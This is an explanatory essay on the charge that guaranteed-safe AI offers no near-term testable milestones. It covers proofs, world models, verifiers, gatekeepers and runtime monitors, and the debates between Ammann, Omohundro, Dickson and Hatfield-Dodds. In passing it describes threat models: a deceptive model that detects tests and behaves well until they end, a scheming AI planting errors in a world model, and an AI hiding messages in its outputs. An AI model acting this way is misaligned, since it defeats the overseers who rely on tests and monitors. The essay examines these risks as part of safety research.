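# The charge that guaranteed-safe AI offers no near-term testable milestones

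## What guaranteed-safe AI promises and what its critics ask for

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of research programmes that try to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within stated safety limits. The name and the common framework date from May 2024, when David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and twelve colleagues published the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They objected that developers now judge safety by trying a model on many inputs, asking experts to attack it and patching whatever bad behaviour turns up, although nobody can try every input or foresee every setting in which people will use the model. Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that AI systems in safety-critical uses should meet standards as strict as those for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical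 devices. Above some level of risk or capability, she thinks developers should have to show that their systems meet those standards.

Critics answer that the programme has produced nothing checkable on frontier models, the most capable current general AI models, and has set no test that would show outsiders whether it is working. The meaning of this charge depends on what kind of guarantee the programme offers. The idea behind that guarantee is much older than the programme.

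### A proof and a test

Formal verification means giving a machine-checked proof that a system meets a written requirement in every case the requirement covers. The one-line program below illustrates this. It is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and returns the larger of two whole numbers.

```
method Larger(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
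{
  if a > b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}
```

The line that begins with "ensures" is the specification, which requires the result to be at least as large as both inputs, whatever they are. A tester would run the program on 3 and 5, then on 5 and 3, then perhaps on two equal numbers and a negative pair. The verifier instead analyzes the program's text without running it. If a is greater than b, the result is a, which is at least a and more than b. Otherwise, the result is b, which is at least a and equal to b. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many pairs of whole numbers, so the specification holds for every pair.

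Edsger Dijkstra argued in *Structured programming* (1969) that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain, so a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception. If a program has a finite set of possible inputs, trying all of them is a proof. For two 8-bit numbers, that takes 65,536 runs, which a computer finishes at once. For two 64-bit numbers, it takes about 3.4 × 10³⁸ runs, or about 10²² years at a billion runs per second.

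A program can be proved to meet its specification even when the specification is wrong. Suppose a careless programmer replaced the body of the program with one that returns a² + b². For whole numbers, that sum is never smaller than a or b, so the new program meets the specification, but it is useless. The specification also needed to require that the result equal either a or b. The official guide to Dafny states that the tool proves that the code matches its annotations, on the assumption that the annotations are correct.

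This approach is attractive for AI because proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a checker for the proof language MetaMath that consists of 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. A proof certificate is a written proof that a small, trusted program can check in this way. The checker accepts a certificate only if every step follows, so the proof is valid whoever wrote it, even a brilliant and malicious AI. Tegmark and Omohundro want to attach such certificates to software. The idea goes back to George Necula's work in the 1990s on "proof-carrying code", in which a program comes with a proof of its good behaviour and the receiving machine checks the proof before running the program.

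### World model, specification and verifier

The program above has effects only inside a computer. An AI system that steers machinery, or advises people who do, also has effects outside it, and a proof about code alone cannot cover those. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore requires three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of the system's environment and of how the system's actions change it. The safety specification defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification, given the world model, and issues a certificate that others can audit.

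One example is a water tank that holds 1,000 litres and must not overflow. An AI controller decides once a minute whether to open the inlet valve, and it tries to fill the tank when electricity for the pump is cheap. Nobody understands how the controller reaches its decisions. The engineers put a simple gate between the controller and the valve. The gate passes on an order to open only when the level sensor reads 900 litres or less, and otherwise keeps the valve shut.

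The world model for this tank can be short. With the valve open, between 0 and 50 litres flow in each minute. With the valve shut, nothing flows in. Households draw off zero or more litres. The sensor reading is within 10 litres of the true level. The model only sets limits on the inflow, without giving an exact value or probabilities. Ammann calls a model of this kind a sound overapproximation. The true inflow may always lie between 37 and 42 litres, but the model would still be correct, which is what matters for a safety proof. The model also needs only a limit on the starting level, not a complete record of the tank's initial state.

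The specification is one inequality: at every minute, the level is at most 1,000 litres.

The verifier then has to connect the two, which here takes a proof of a few lines. Suppose the level at some minute is at most 960 litres. If the sensor reads 900 or less, the true level is at most 910, and a minute of inflow brings it to at most 960. If the sensor reads more than 900, the gate keeps the valve shut and the level cannot rise. In both cases the level is still at most 960 a minute later. So a tank that starts at or below 960 litres never rises above it, which leaves 40 litres to spare. The argument covers every possible sequence of orders, even from a hostile controller, because it uses no facts about the controller.

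Real valves stick, so suppose the engineers add to the world model a probability of at most p that the valve fails to stay shut in any one minute. The chance of at least one such failure in N minutes is then at most N × p, and so is the chance of an overflow. A year has 525,600 minutes. If p is one in a billion, the verifier can certify a risk of at most about 0.05 per cent a year. If p is one in 100,000, the bound is more than 5, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The theorem is still true and the certificate valid, but they are useless to the people who live below the tank. Specialists call such a bound vacuous.

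A shorter period can make the bound useful. For a single day, the same poor valve gives a bound of about 1.4 per cent. The 2024 paper proposes something similar for AI systems, which would be deployed for a limited time and then either verified again or shut down into a safe mode. For the tank, this helps only if the daily check finds bad valves. Otherwise the daily risks add up to the same uninformative bound over the full period. Ammann also recommends monitoring the running system. If the flow meter ever showed 60 litres a minute, the world model would be false, the certificate would no longer apply, and a cautious backup would have to take over.

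The tank's safety specification omits much of what its owners want. A valve that never opens would satisfy it but leave the households without water. Ammann addresses this by using the safety specification to define the states the system must avoid, and a separate requirement to set the goal it should reach. She says the framework does not try to specify human values as a whole. She thinks it suits fields with solid science behind them, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety in it.

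### Grades of guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades each of the three parts on a scale that starts at 0. For world models, level 0 means no explicit model, only the assumptions implicit in the training data. Higher levels include, in ascending order, learned simulators that nobody can interpret, causal models that human experts have audited, and models proven to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. The scale for specifications runs from no specification to a complete statement of everything people might want in every context. The tank's specification covers one kind of harm in one place, so it is far below the top of that scale.

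Whether a verifier's result counts as a guarantee depends on its level on the scale. The lower levels are forms of testing, which yield evidence but no certificate. At levels 6 and 7, the verifier has a proof that its estimate of the risk would converge to a correct limit if the computation ran for long enough. Ammann concedes that nobody can fully trust the estimate at any given moment, since the computation may have missed some way for things to go wrong, but one can trust that more computing improves it. At levels 8 and 9, the verifier proves a sound bound, a figure that the risk certainly does not exceed within the model, such as the 0.05 per cent for the tank. A yes-or-no proof, like the one for the tank with a perfect valve, is stronger still. The framework's authors accept convergence proofs, bounds and yes-or-no proofs as quantitative guarantees, but only the last two give a number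 to act on to someone who must decide today whether to switch a system on.

A high grade in one column does not make up for a low one in another. For example, a level 9 bound that rests on an unreadable simulator limits only what happens in the simulator.

### The parts of the charge

The complaint that this programme has no near-term testable milestones combines several separate complaints. In the comments under Ammann's reply, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software engineer who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, called the agenda vaporware and asked to see a demonstration project. A demonstration would answer only some of these complaints.

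One part of the charge is that the published guarantees cover small programs, small networks and simple machines, but none covers a frontier model, the kind that gives people reason to worry.

Another criticism is that the promises lack dates. A promise that a method will work "with sufficient investment", or once AI tools have improved, can remain unresolved indefinitely. The convergence proofs at levels 6 and 7 have a smaller version of this problem, because unless they include a rate, they don't show how much computing a useful figure would take.

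Another problem is the lack of a failure condition, meaning an advance statement of what would count as missing the target. Without one, a deadline is easy to meet because almost any work finished by then can pass for progress.

The last part of the complaint is that even if every project on a toy domain, a problem kept small on purpose, succeeds, it may tell us little about large ones, because nothing explains why the method should still work as problems grow. A tank whose level a computer records in whole litres has about a thousand states. Two such tanks have about a million between them, and ten have about 10³⁰. A clever argument can avoid checking the states one by one, as the argument about 960 litres did, but somebody has to find it, and for a power grid somebody must first write a credible world model.

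Critics sometimes sum all of this up as "unfalsifiable", and at other times they mean only that the programme is premature. A programme is unfalsifiable if no result, at any time, would count against it. It is premature if its methods or tools are not yet ready for the test that matters. Suppose a team promises a certified controller for a national grid by 2040, names an outside judge, and agrees to call the approach a failure if the certificate does not exist by then. That programme would be falsifiable, but in 2026 it would also be premature. A team that publishes a new verified program every month but never says what result would change its mind is not premature, but its approach is unfalsifiable. Another commenter defended the agenda against Hatfield-Dodds on the ground that the 2024 paper was less than a year old, which answered the charge of prematurity but not that of unfalsifiability.

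### Five questions for each case

Advocates have named several things that could be tested, from a bet about a lock to a staged government programme. Each is a milestone in the sense that advocates promised a result in advance, and the same five questions apply to all of them.

1. Is the milestone dated?
2. What would count as failure?
3. Who judges?
4. Is a frontier model involved, and as object or as tool?
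5. What would success show about the central claim?

Who judges a milestone matters more here than in most fields, because formal verification seems to make a judge unnecessary. A proof checker can determine whether a certificate is valid, but not whether the specification captures what people cared about, as the a² + b² program showed, or whether the world model fits the world. A person or organization has to decide those questions, and it matters whether that judge is the team itself, its funder or someone with a stake in the other side.

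The fourth question requires distinguishing between a frontier model as the object of a proof and as a tool for writing one. The model is the object when somebody proves something about the model itself, for example that no input of a certain kind can make it give a certain kind of answer. If it helps to write a proof about something else, such as the gate on the water tank, it is the tool. The phrase "a guarantee for frontier AI" can refer to either, though they are very different achievements. Much of the advocates' writing is about using models as tools. Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to help discover algorithms, write programs and find proofs. But they predict that the powerful systems people deploy with proofs attached will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify easily. Ammann largely agrees with the critics that the weights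 of a large model, the billions of learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are beyond formal reasoning. The guarantees she has in mind are about the formal world model, which may contain small neural networks but nothing near the size of a frontier model.

Steve Omohundro describes a mixed case in a comment on the same post. A large model may run any computation, but it must provide both a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification. A gatekeeper lets the solution affect the world only if the proof checks out. People want protection from the frontier model itself, but the theorem covers only its proposed solution and not its inner workings. By the definition above, it counts as a tool.

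The central claim, to which the fifth question refers, is that a world model, a specification and a verifier can together give a quantitative safety guarantee for AI systems too capable to be shown safe by tests alone. Ammann does not promise complete safety, and she has in mind systems that could greatly help people cause large-scale harm but could not yet discover and exploit new physics by computation alone. The claim still covers far more than any single program or machine. A flawless certificate for the water tank would show that the three parts fit together, but only on a problem that a competent engineer could have solved without them. A certificate for a regional power grid controlled by a frontier model would bear directly on the claim if it gave a useful bound and outside engineers had tried and failed to break its world model.

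## The dispute over whether the programme can be tested soon

No single critic has published the whole charge, which combines different complaints from several people. The term "near-term" comes from an August 2024 essay in which Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification will not give strong guarantees against major AI threats any time soon. Zac Hatfield-Dodds contributed the word "vaporware" and the demand for a demonstration. Another commenter under Nora Ammann's reply thought that most of the proposal was either in its infancy or needed AI so capable that the plan would no longer matter.

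Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates restrict themselves to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but say that the world needs rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when they discuss importance. He admitted that different people often make these two arguments. The complaint still matters for testing, because a success in a closed domain would support the claim of feasibility without showing that anyone can provide the guarantees that make the programme important.

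One defender thought the label "vaporware" unfair, because no researcher they knew of had promised a significant project for 2024, and several thought that conceptual work should come first. The defender added that various funders, including the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), were already paying for projects that should serve as tests. This is a good answer to the charge that the programme broke its promises, but it also concedes that the programme made few promises in its first year.

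### Dickson's argument

Dickson points out that no DNA synthesis machine in use today comes with a proof that it cannot make smallpox, and no drone comes with a proof that it cannot crash. Such proofs would be worth a great deal of money even without advanced AI, so he thinks that if they were remotely practical, several examples would come to mind at once.

The closest example Dickson finds is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool that explores every state a design can reach, which let them rule out design errors for all legal inputs. Their proof did not cover the physics of the landing or the possibility that a transistor might fail on the way. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect verification would leave the other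 80 per cent.

The argument is that a proof works on symbols, so a proof about the world needs rules that describe the relevant part of the world in symbols. For the threats that worry people most, those rules would have to cover living bodies and human minds, and biology has no complete set of rules at that scale. Even with perfect rules, a proof would need data about the starting state. The conclusion is that the guarantees won't exist soon because neither the rules nor the data will.

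Dickson's main example is DNA synthesis. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that a verifier could show, for a given machine and a given sequence, that the risk of a harmful use stays below a conservative limit. Dickson replies that the only precise way to predict what a new virus does to a person is to simulate the virus and the whole body over years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single "minimal" cell, which has about two billion atoms and is much simpler than a human cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Even if each were as simple as the minimal cell, simulating one body for a year would take about 10¹⁸ such simulations, without counting any interaction between cells.

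The data are as far off as the rules. In 2024, Google scientists finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, roughly a millionth of the whole. It contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Viren Jain, one of the scientists, thought a map of an entire brain was unlikely within the next few decades.

Dickson expects AI to help little with the hard part of the work, which is writing the model and the specification. He accepts that it will help with finding proofs, but that step comes later. Experts have already spent millions of hours on the underlying science, and he doubts that more hours of the same kind from an AI at the level of a human expert would be enough. If only a superhuman AI can build the models, the safety method will not be ready until after that AI exists.

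Dickson's last point is that certificates for physical systems would need intensive and continuous inspection. Anyone can check a mathematical proof, but a buyer of a DNA synthesis machine must also know that their machine matches the one described in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden back door. A person who talks to a chatbot over the internet has no way to know which system is at the other end.

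The weakest part of the charge is its argument from the past record of proofs. Proofs have been rare partly because they took experts years, and that can change. Omohundro accepts that the slow spread of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles, but he expects both the need for them and the tools to change quickly. The arguments about models and data are harder to answer because they do not depend on how long proofs take.

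Dickson's conclusion is itself a forecast. One drone with a credible proof that it will not hurt anyone would refute it, but he does not say when the "near term" ends, so there is no deadline after which his opponents would have to concede.

### Limits in place of exact predictions

Omohundro answered that physics does have complete rules. The Standard Model and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary human experience, and each branch of engineering has its own simpler models and design rules on top of them. This answers only half of the objection, because nobody can compute a cell from the Standard Model, let alone a body, and Dickson's examples are about the difficulty of getting usable predictions from the laws.

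The point about design rules is better. Bridge builders follow design rules rather than simulating every atom, and their bridges last. Omohundro adds that anyone can check a proof that a design obeys the rules, so a client no longer has to trust an expert who may be incompetent or corrupt. But such a proof is only as good as the rules. Engineers trust the rules for bridges because of long experience, and there is no comparable record for an AI that can look for ways around its rules.

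Ammann's main reply is that Dickson asks for more than a safety proof needs. As with the inflow to the water tank, the model has to give correct limits, not exact values. She argues that, in his own example, one can show that a virus cannot infect people without predicting how often a patient will cough. One could model every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, each within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no viral protein can bring about entry into the cell, the virus is harmless. She accepts that this method would also reject some useful gene therapies.

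With this change, the computation is no longer absurd but is still very hard, and Ammann says it is beyond current capabilities in various ways. The change also narrows the claim, because a conservative model errs on the safe side only about the dangers its builders thought to include. Dickson had mentioned a second route to harm, in which somebody uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a sequence directly into a cell's DNA. That sequence needs no viral protein to get in, so a certificate about viral entry would not cover it.

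Omohundro has a different solution to the same problem. He says that he and Max Tegmark meant for a biosafety board to list the permitted sequences and for a gatekeeper to stop the machine from making anything else. The machine was never meant to work out which sequences are safe, he says. Their 2023 paper seems more ambitious, because it describes an AI that refuses to synthesize designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". Still, a team could build and attack the version with a list within a year or two. Biologists would supply all the knowledge about harm, and the proof would cover only a comparison of two strings of letters and the hardware that enforces the result. Such a proof would be useful, but it would fall far short of proving that a new molecule is safe.

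### Short periods, monitors and existing uses

Dickson allows for one kind of guarantee, about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods. Ammann thinks that short periods can be enough. She describes black-box simplex, which pairs an advanced controller that nobody understands with a simple, cautious one. The verifier looks ahead by at least two time steps and checks that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety. If the next steps would make that impossible, the cautious controller takes over. The verifier therefore does not have to show that the advanced controller is safe for ever.

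The water tank works similarly. Shutting the valve always stops the level from rising, so a gate that checks one minute ahead protects the tank as long as the valve works. The method depends on having a safe fallback action. A grid operator can often disconnect a line, but nobody can recall a pathogen after its release, or a persuasive message after someone has acted on it. For such harms, a proof that covers the next two steps gives little assurance unless it rules out the first step.

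AI agents, systems in which a language model plans and takes actions with software tools, now provide some evidence. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing what such agents may do. Monitoring at run time was the only approach with a demonstrated use in production, and its guarantees reached one step or a short way ahead. So Ammann was right that short guarantees are practical, at least in software. The review also describes a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task. Two benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 showed the same general pattern, in which a series of checked steps can still end badly or leave the task unfinished.

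Monitoring is also Ammann's answer to the worry that the world model may be wrong. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says that it would be "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. However, the guarantee puts an upper limit on the risk only if the model is true, so monitoring is still useful for checking the model. Hatfield-Dodds has noticed, though, that an ordinary reader would take "guarantee" to mean more than the method delivers. Another commenter, who works on guaranteed-safe AI and compares it to one slice of Swiss cheese among several, called the name a misnomer for the same reason.

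A monitor also has to detect an error before it causes harm. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned to play in simulation. The bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to model, and the engineers represented it in the simulation with an abstraction that used three extra springs. Google DeepMind reports that the robot won 13 of 29 matches against people, beating all the beginners and none of the advanced players. As Ammann says, the abstraction has no certified limit on its error, though a monitor could detect a mismatch and hand over to a backup. If the monitor detected the mismatch too late, the harm would be a lost point.

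Ammann also points to existing or near-term uses in passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles. Her software examples are seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full formal proof, and a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that used formal methods to remove exploitable bugs. These cases show that formal guarantees can be used outside the laboratory. They are weaker evidence against Dickson's argument, since he had already discussed the Mars lander and autonomous vehicles and found that the proofs in both were about software and simplified models. Ammann concedes that the existing systems took a great deal of labour and are simpler than those the guaranteed-safe AI programme must handle.

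### Hatfield-Dodds's three objections

Hatfield-Dodds gave his criticism in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, speaking for himself, not his employer. He is not hostile to the field. He maintained Hypothesis, a tool that tests Python programs by generating random inputs and checking that stated properties hold, and he says about a million developers use it. He declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* because he did not believe its core claims.

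He argues first that nobody can reason formally about the weights of a modern model. Even a small one has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. It also computes with floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. In the common 64-bit format, for example, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶. A proof that treats these values as real numbers therefore describes a different system from the one that runs.

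Ammann and Omohundro largely accept this objection, as their preference for gatekeepers shows. Omohundro notes that researchers can prove limits on the outputs of simpler networks, but agrees that this is unlikely to be practical for the large ones now in use. The objection therefore does not count against what these two advocates propose. The critics are still right about one part of the charge, because the programme will not soon produce a theorem about the inside of a frontier model.

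The next objection is that a world model and a specification only shift the problem to persuading people that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He said that requiring a DNA synthesizer to prove its products safe for humans asks for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The proof would need quantum chemistry, and biologists do not yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

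Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that her approach makes them explicit so that others can inspect them. Shifting a problem to the assumptions can be progress if people can work on it there. For example, an engineer who doubts the assumption that the inflow to a tank stays below 50 litres a minute can measure it. The reply is weakest where nobody knows how to write the assumption down.

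Ammann says the programme is meant for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could model and exploit their users. A commenter with some doctoral training in program synthesis asked how anyone would write a sound set of limits for human psychology. Ammann's scheme tries to avoid the need for such limits. The AI must supply a solution, a proof that it is correct and a proof that it is the only correct one. It can then either give that answer or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information, which leaves very little room for a hidden message.

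Requiring a unique correct answer works for some problems, such as listing a whole number's prime factors in ascending order. But many programs can meet the same specification, as can many bridge designs. If 1,024 answers are acceptable, the choice among them can carry 10 bits of information, and the number grows quickly with longer answers. Ammann would allow a weaker rule that caps how much information the choice can carry. The same commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would fit a rule of correctness and uniqueness. That is a good question for the programme because it has a numerical answer, and a low fraction would count against the programme.

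Hatfield-Dodds's remaining objection concerns the plan to use AI to write verified tools. He likes the plan but denies that it can replace work on the safety of general AI. He argues that explicit software will not match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people will keep using learned systems and their risks will remain. He also expects someone to turn a tool into an agent, which takes only a trivial loop of asking it what action to take next and feeding the answer to a robot.

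Omohundro answers that nobody needs to give up machine learning, since a powerful learned system could work behind a gatekeeper, without goals of its own or the freedom to act. He agrees that people can easily turn tools into agents, so he wants provable controls on the hardware that AI runs on. The tool's safety would then depend on a much larger project, which would have to cover the machines of people who do not want the controls.

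The same disagreement came up over cybersecurity. Ammann argues that verified software could end the contest between attackers and defenders for critical systems. Hatfield-Dodds welcomed better software security but said that it was "not really an AI safety agenda", and later added that it could be part of one. Others replied that a laboratory with poor security may lose its model to a hostile state, so secure software protects every other safety plan. They have a point, but verified software could support AI safety in this way even if a world model, a specification and a verifier cannot contain a dangerous AI. Software security is also where the advocates can most easily produce results soon.

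### Whether AI will do the work in time

Advocates answer most questions about speed by saying that AI will do the work. Omohundro expects that AI systems will soon build other systems with verified proofs of safety "rapidly and cheaply". In one of the few statements in the dispute that give a date, he reported in his reply to Dickson that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. He predicted that this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications.

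He was right about the proving itself. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped notice for years. Ammann's earlier evidence was that success rates on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year. Work on real libraries is much stronger evidence, and any remaining doubt that AI can do most of the proving is based on the situation in 2024.

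Dickson had not doubted it. He claimed that modelling and specification would cause the delay, and people who do this work now describe that problem. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which an Anthropic engineer had a model formalize a software package and got 16 proposed fixes from a couple of short prompts. They call the result good news, but say that such a run does not yet show that the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to the specification, the model and the choice of assumptions. Both work for a verification company, which has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The review of 38 studies supports it, finding that when language models translate ordinary language into formal requirements, the results are usually well formed but often do not mean what the person meant, in which case a verifier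 will prove the wrong thing and report success.

Ammann expects AI to help here too. It could suggest parts of a model, or find surprising consequences of a draft that help an expert notice what is missing. She does not want to automate the work fully, because a mistaken or scheming AI could put errors into the model meant to contain it. This caution is sensible, but it limits how much AI can speed up the work. If human experts must read and understand every world model, their time becomes the bottleneck once proofs take almost no effort to produce. An informative test would therefore measure how large a model experts can audit with AI help, and how many planted errors they miss.

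Estimates of the total effort are rough. One commenter put it at 5 to 10 years of a "Manhattan project". The figure gives a sense of scale, but the years count only from when someone funds the project, so it sets no date by which the work would be late. The advocates' bet on an unpickable lock and ARIA's staged milestones were attempts to be more definite.

### The same objection to evaluations

Advocates also make the same charge against empirical safety work. ARIA argued in the first thesis for its Safeguarded AI programme that passing an evaluation gives little confidence about how a model will handle untested inputs. If so, empirical work also has no test of what matters most, and it is unfair to demand one from guaranteed-safe AI alone.

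Suppose a model fails on each use with probability p, independently of other uses. Its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent when p is one in 1,000 and n is 3,000. So 3,000 clean tests are just enough to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate above one in 1,000. At that rate, a service with a million uses a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion with the same confidence would take about three billion clean tests.

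Even these figures hold only if the tests resemble later use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives two reasons they might not. An attacker picks the inputs most likely to cause harm, and may be better at finding them than the testers were. A deceptive model might detect a test and behave well until it is over. In either case, more tests of the same kind do not help much.

The reply is therefore correct, and it fairly answers someone who says that money should go to evaluations because they can show a model to be safe. But it does not show that guaranteed-safe AI can be tested, even if evaluations have the same defect.

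Evaluations and guaranteed-safe AI are also less alike than the reply suggests. An evaluation cannot prove that a model is safe, but it can show that one is unsafe. A laboratory can find out this month whether its newest frontier model will help with a certain attack. Finding such flaws is valuable, even though people usually quote Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence as a complaint about testing. Guaranteed-safe AI would fail in a comparable way if a certified system caused the harm its certificate excluded, or if a serious attempt at certification produced no useful bound, though somebody would have to say in advance which attempts count as serious.

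The problem of untested conditions also applies to proofs. Suppose a verifier proves that the risk is at most b if the world model is right, and let m be the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The real risk is then at most b + m. If b is one in a billion and m is one in 100, the total is about one in 100, and a better proof would hardly change it. The proof gives no value for m, which people can estimate only by comparing the model with the world through experiments, attacks and experience in use. Guaranteed-safe AI therefore needs empirical tests too, and its advocates could schedule tests of world models now.

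Specialists in AI safety have tended to favour work with quick feedback. In *Expert Survey* (2025), 53 experts rated 105 research areas from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability. Each area's score, out of 25, is the product of its two average ratings. Practical evaluation and monitoring scored higher than theoretical work. Forecasting AI capabilities ranked first, and six of the top ten areas were about better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents scored 19.70, with 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability. Evaluations of cyber capabilities scored 19.13.

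The exact order deserves little weight. Nine people rated agent monitoring, and only four rated cyber evaluations. If one of those four had scored tractability one point higher, the total for cyber evaluations would have risen by about 1.1, enough to put it above monitoring. The broad preference is more informative, but work scores high on tractability if it is likely to make progress, and an area can advance steadily without ever showing that a powerful system is safe.

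## The list of challenge problems and the bet on an unpickable lock

Advocates of provable safety have twice published lists of work that other people could start on. Tegmark and Omohundro closed their 2023 paper with 13 "challenge problems". On 9 August 2024, Ben Goldhaber posted a list of 14 projects after discussions with Omohundro. If the programme has near-term milestones, they should be on these lists.

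Tegmark and Omohundro expected readers to call the work premature, since nobody can yet formally specify "don't harm humans". They answered that proofs can already bring large gains where the requirement is easy to specify, as in computer security. That is a reason to begin with modest problems, which should also be the easiest to give a pass condition, a statement of what result would count as success.

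### Twenty-seven tasks and how they could end

The table sorts all 27 tasks by that standard. Some of the placements are debatable.

| How the task could end | 2023 list | 2024 list |
|---|---|---|
| With a result that an outsider could check | Interpretability puzzles with known answers | An unpickable mechanical lock |
| With a checkable result, once somebody fills in a missing limit, attacker or system | Probability bounds for programs; tamper detection; hardware that is easy to inspect; networks that withstand attack; applications such as AI with an expiry date | Translation between formal languages; provable bounds for machine learning; provable safety in one domain; secure hardware components; small demonstration networks |
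| At no particular point | Automated verification; verification benchmarks; quantum verification; automated interpretability; a theory of provable hardware; provable governance; trustworthy sensors | Better ways to write specifications; specifications for physical systems; models of security and cryptography; a model of mechanical engineering; a specification library; a development process; simulations of real systems; industry coordination |

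None of the 27 challenge problems has a deadline or a judge. Fifteen are open-ended, though people can still measure progress on some of them. For example, Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that success rates in automated verification had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. But he and Omohundro had never said what rate would count as solving the problem.

Ten tasks seem to be tests with one part left unspecified. Project 6 in *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) is to show that an adversary with specified capabilities cannot push a system into a specified unsafe state. The gate on the water tank already does this, with the controller as the adversary and an overflow as the unsafe state. A team could therefore complete the project in an afternoon by choosing a tank, or spend decades on it by choosing a national grid.

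Tegmark and Omohundro also did not say how much time, money or access an attacker should have when testing several of the applications on the 2023 list. One is an AI program that cannot run after a built-in expiry date. Another is a chip that needs a steady supply of digital tokens to keep working, so that a regulator can stop it by withholding them. Both ideas are testable in principle, because an attacker could try to run the expired program or forge the tokens.

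Of the problems on the 2023 list, the interpretability puzzles come closest to having a real pass condition. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal parts. To make a puzzle, somebody writes a verified program, uses it to generate training data, and trains a network on the data until it does the task well. Researchers then receive the network, and perhaps the data, but not the program, and must automatically recover the program or an equivalent one. Tegmark and Omohundro's example is Quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists.

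Even here the answer key is incomplete. Every correct sorting method gives the same result for a given list, so a network trained on Quicksort's results may have learned a different method. Researchers can use the key to check that a recovered program sorts, but not that it describes what happens inside the network. Frontier models have no answer key at all.

Project 8 on the 2024 list comes closest to having a pass condition. Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested simulating mechanical locks and ways of picking them, verifying human designs, and having AI generate designs that provably cannot be picked. The 2023 paper had already called for a formal theory of hardware, including locks.

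### Projects that should happen

Zac Hatfield-Dodds replied under the list that most of the proposals were "far too vague" for him to have an opinion on. He offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to 10 to 1, that the unpickable lock and project 3, provable bounds for machine learning, would fail. He was also willing to discuss bets on other projects with a physical component, once both sides had agreed how to judge them. He proposed that the bets be placed by the end of 2024 and settled by the end of 2026, unless the parties agreed otherwise.

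Omohundro declined to bet. He wrote that he was not saying the projects would happen, "but rather that they should happen". He called them important, not easy, and said he saw no huge barriers to them. No outcome can refute the claim that a project should happen. His claim about barriers could be shown to be wrong, but only if somebody makes a few serious attempts at the projects.

The strategy that accompanied the list made attempts at the problems less likely. Goldhaber and Omohundro recommended preparing for powerful future AI tools rather than starting large projects with the tools of 2024. In their example, a software team spends a year building a system that controls an industrial process safely, although two years later an AI tool might produce a formally verified version in an afternoon. If they were right about the tools, waiting was sensible, but it also put off the evidence indefinitely.

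A commenter with experience in cryptography raised a different difficulty. The document opens with the prospect of superhuman AI in 2028 or 2029, but when pressed, Omohundro gave the example of proving that prediction markets and voting schemes run as designed. The commenter thought this more feasible, but it would do nothing about an AI-designed bioweapon. Omohundro answered that only the initial stage was this modest, because nobody can fully trust an advanced system until the hardware and software it runs on are secure. That is a good reason to do the early projects, but their success would not test the harder stages.

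### The terms of the bet

Goldhaber accepted the bet on the lock. Hatfield-Dodds had called it "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach", and Goldhaber agreed that it was a crux for many parts of the agenda. Advocates and critics of guaranteed-safe AI rarely agree in advance on what would count as evidence for or against it.

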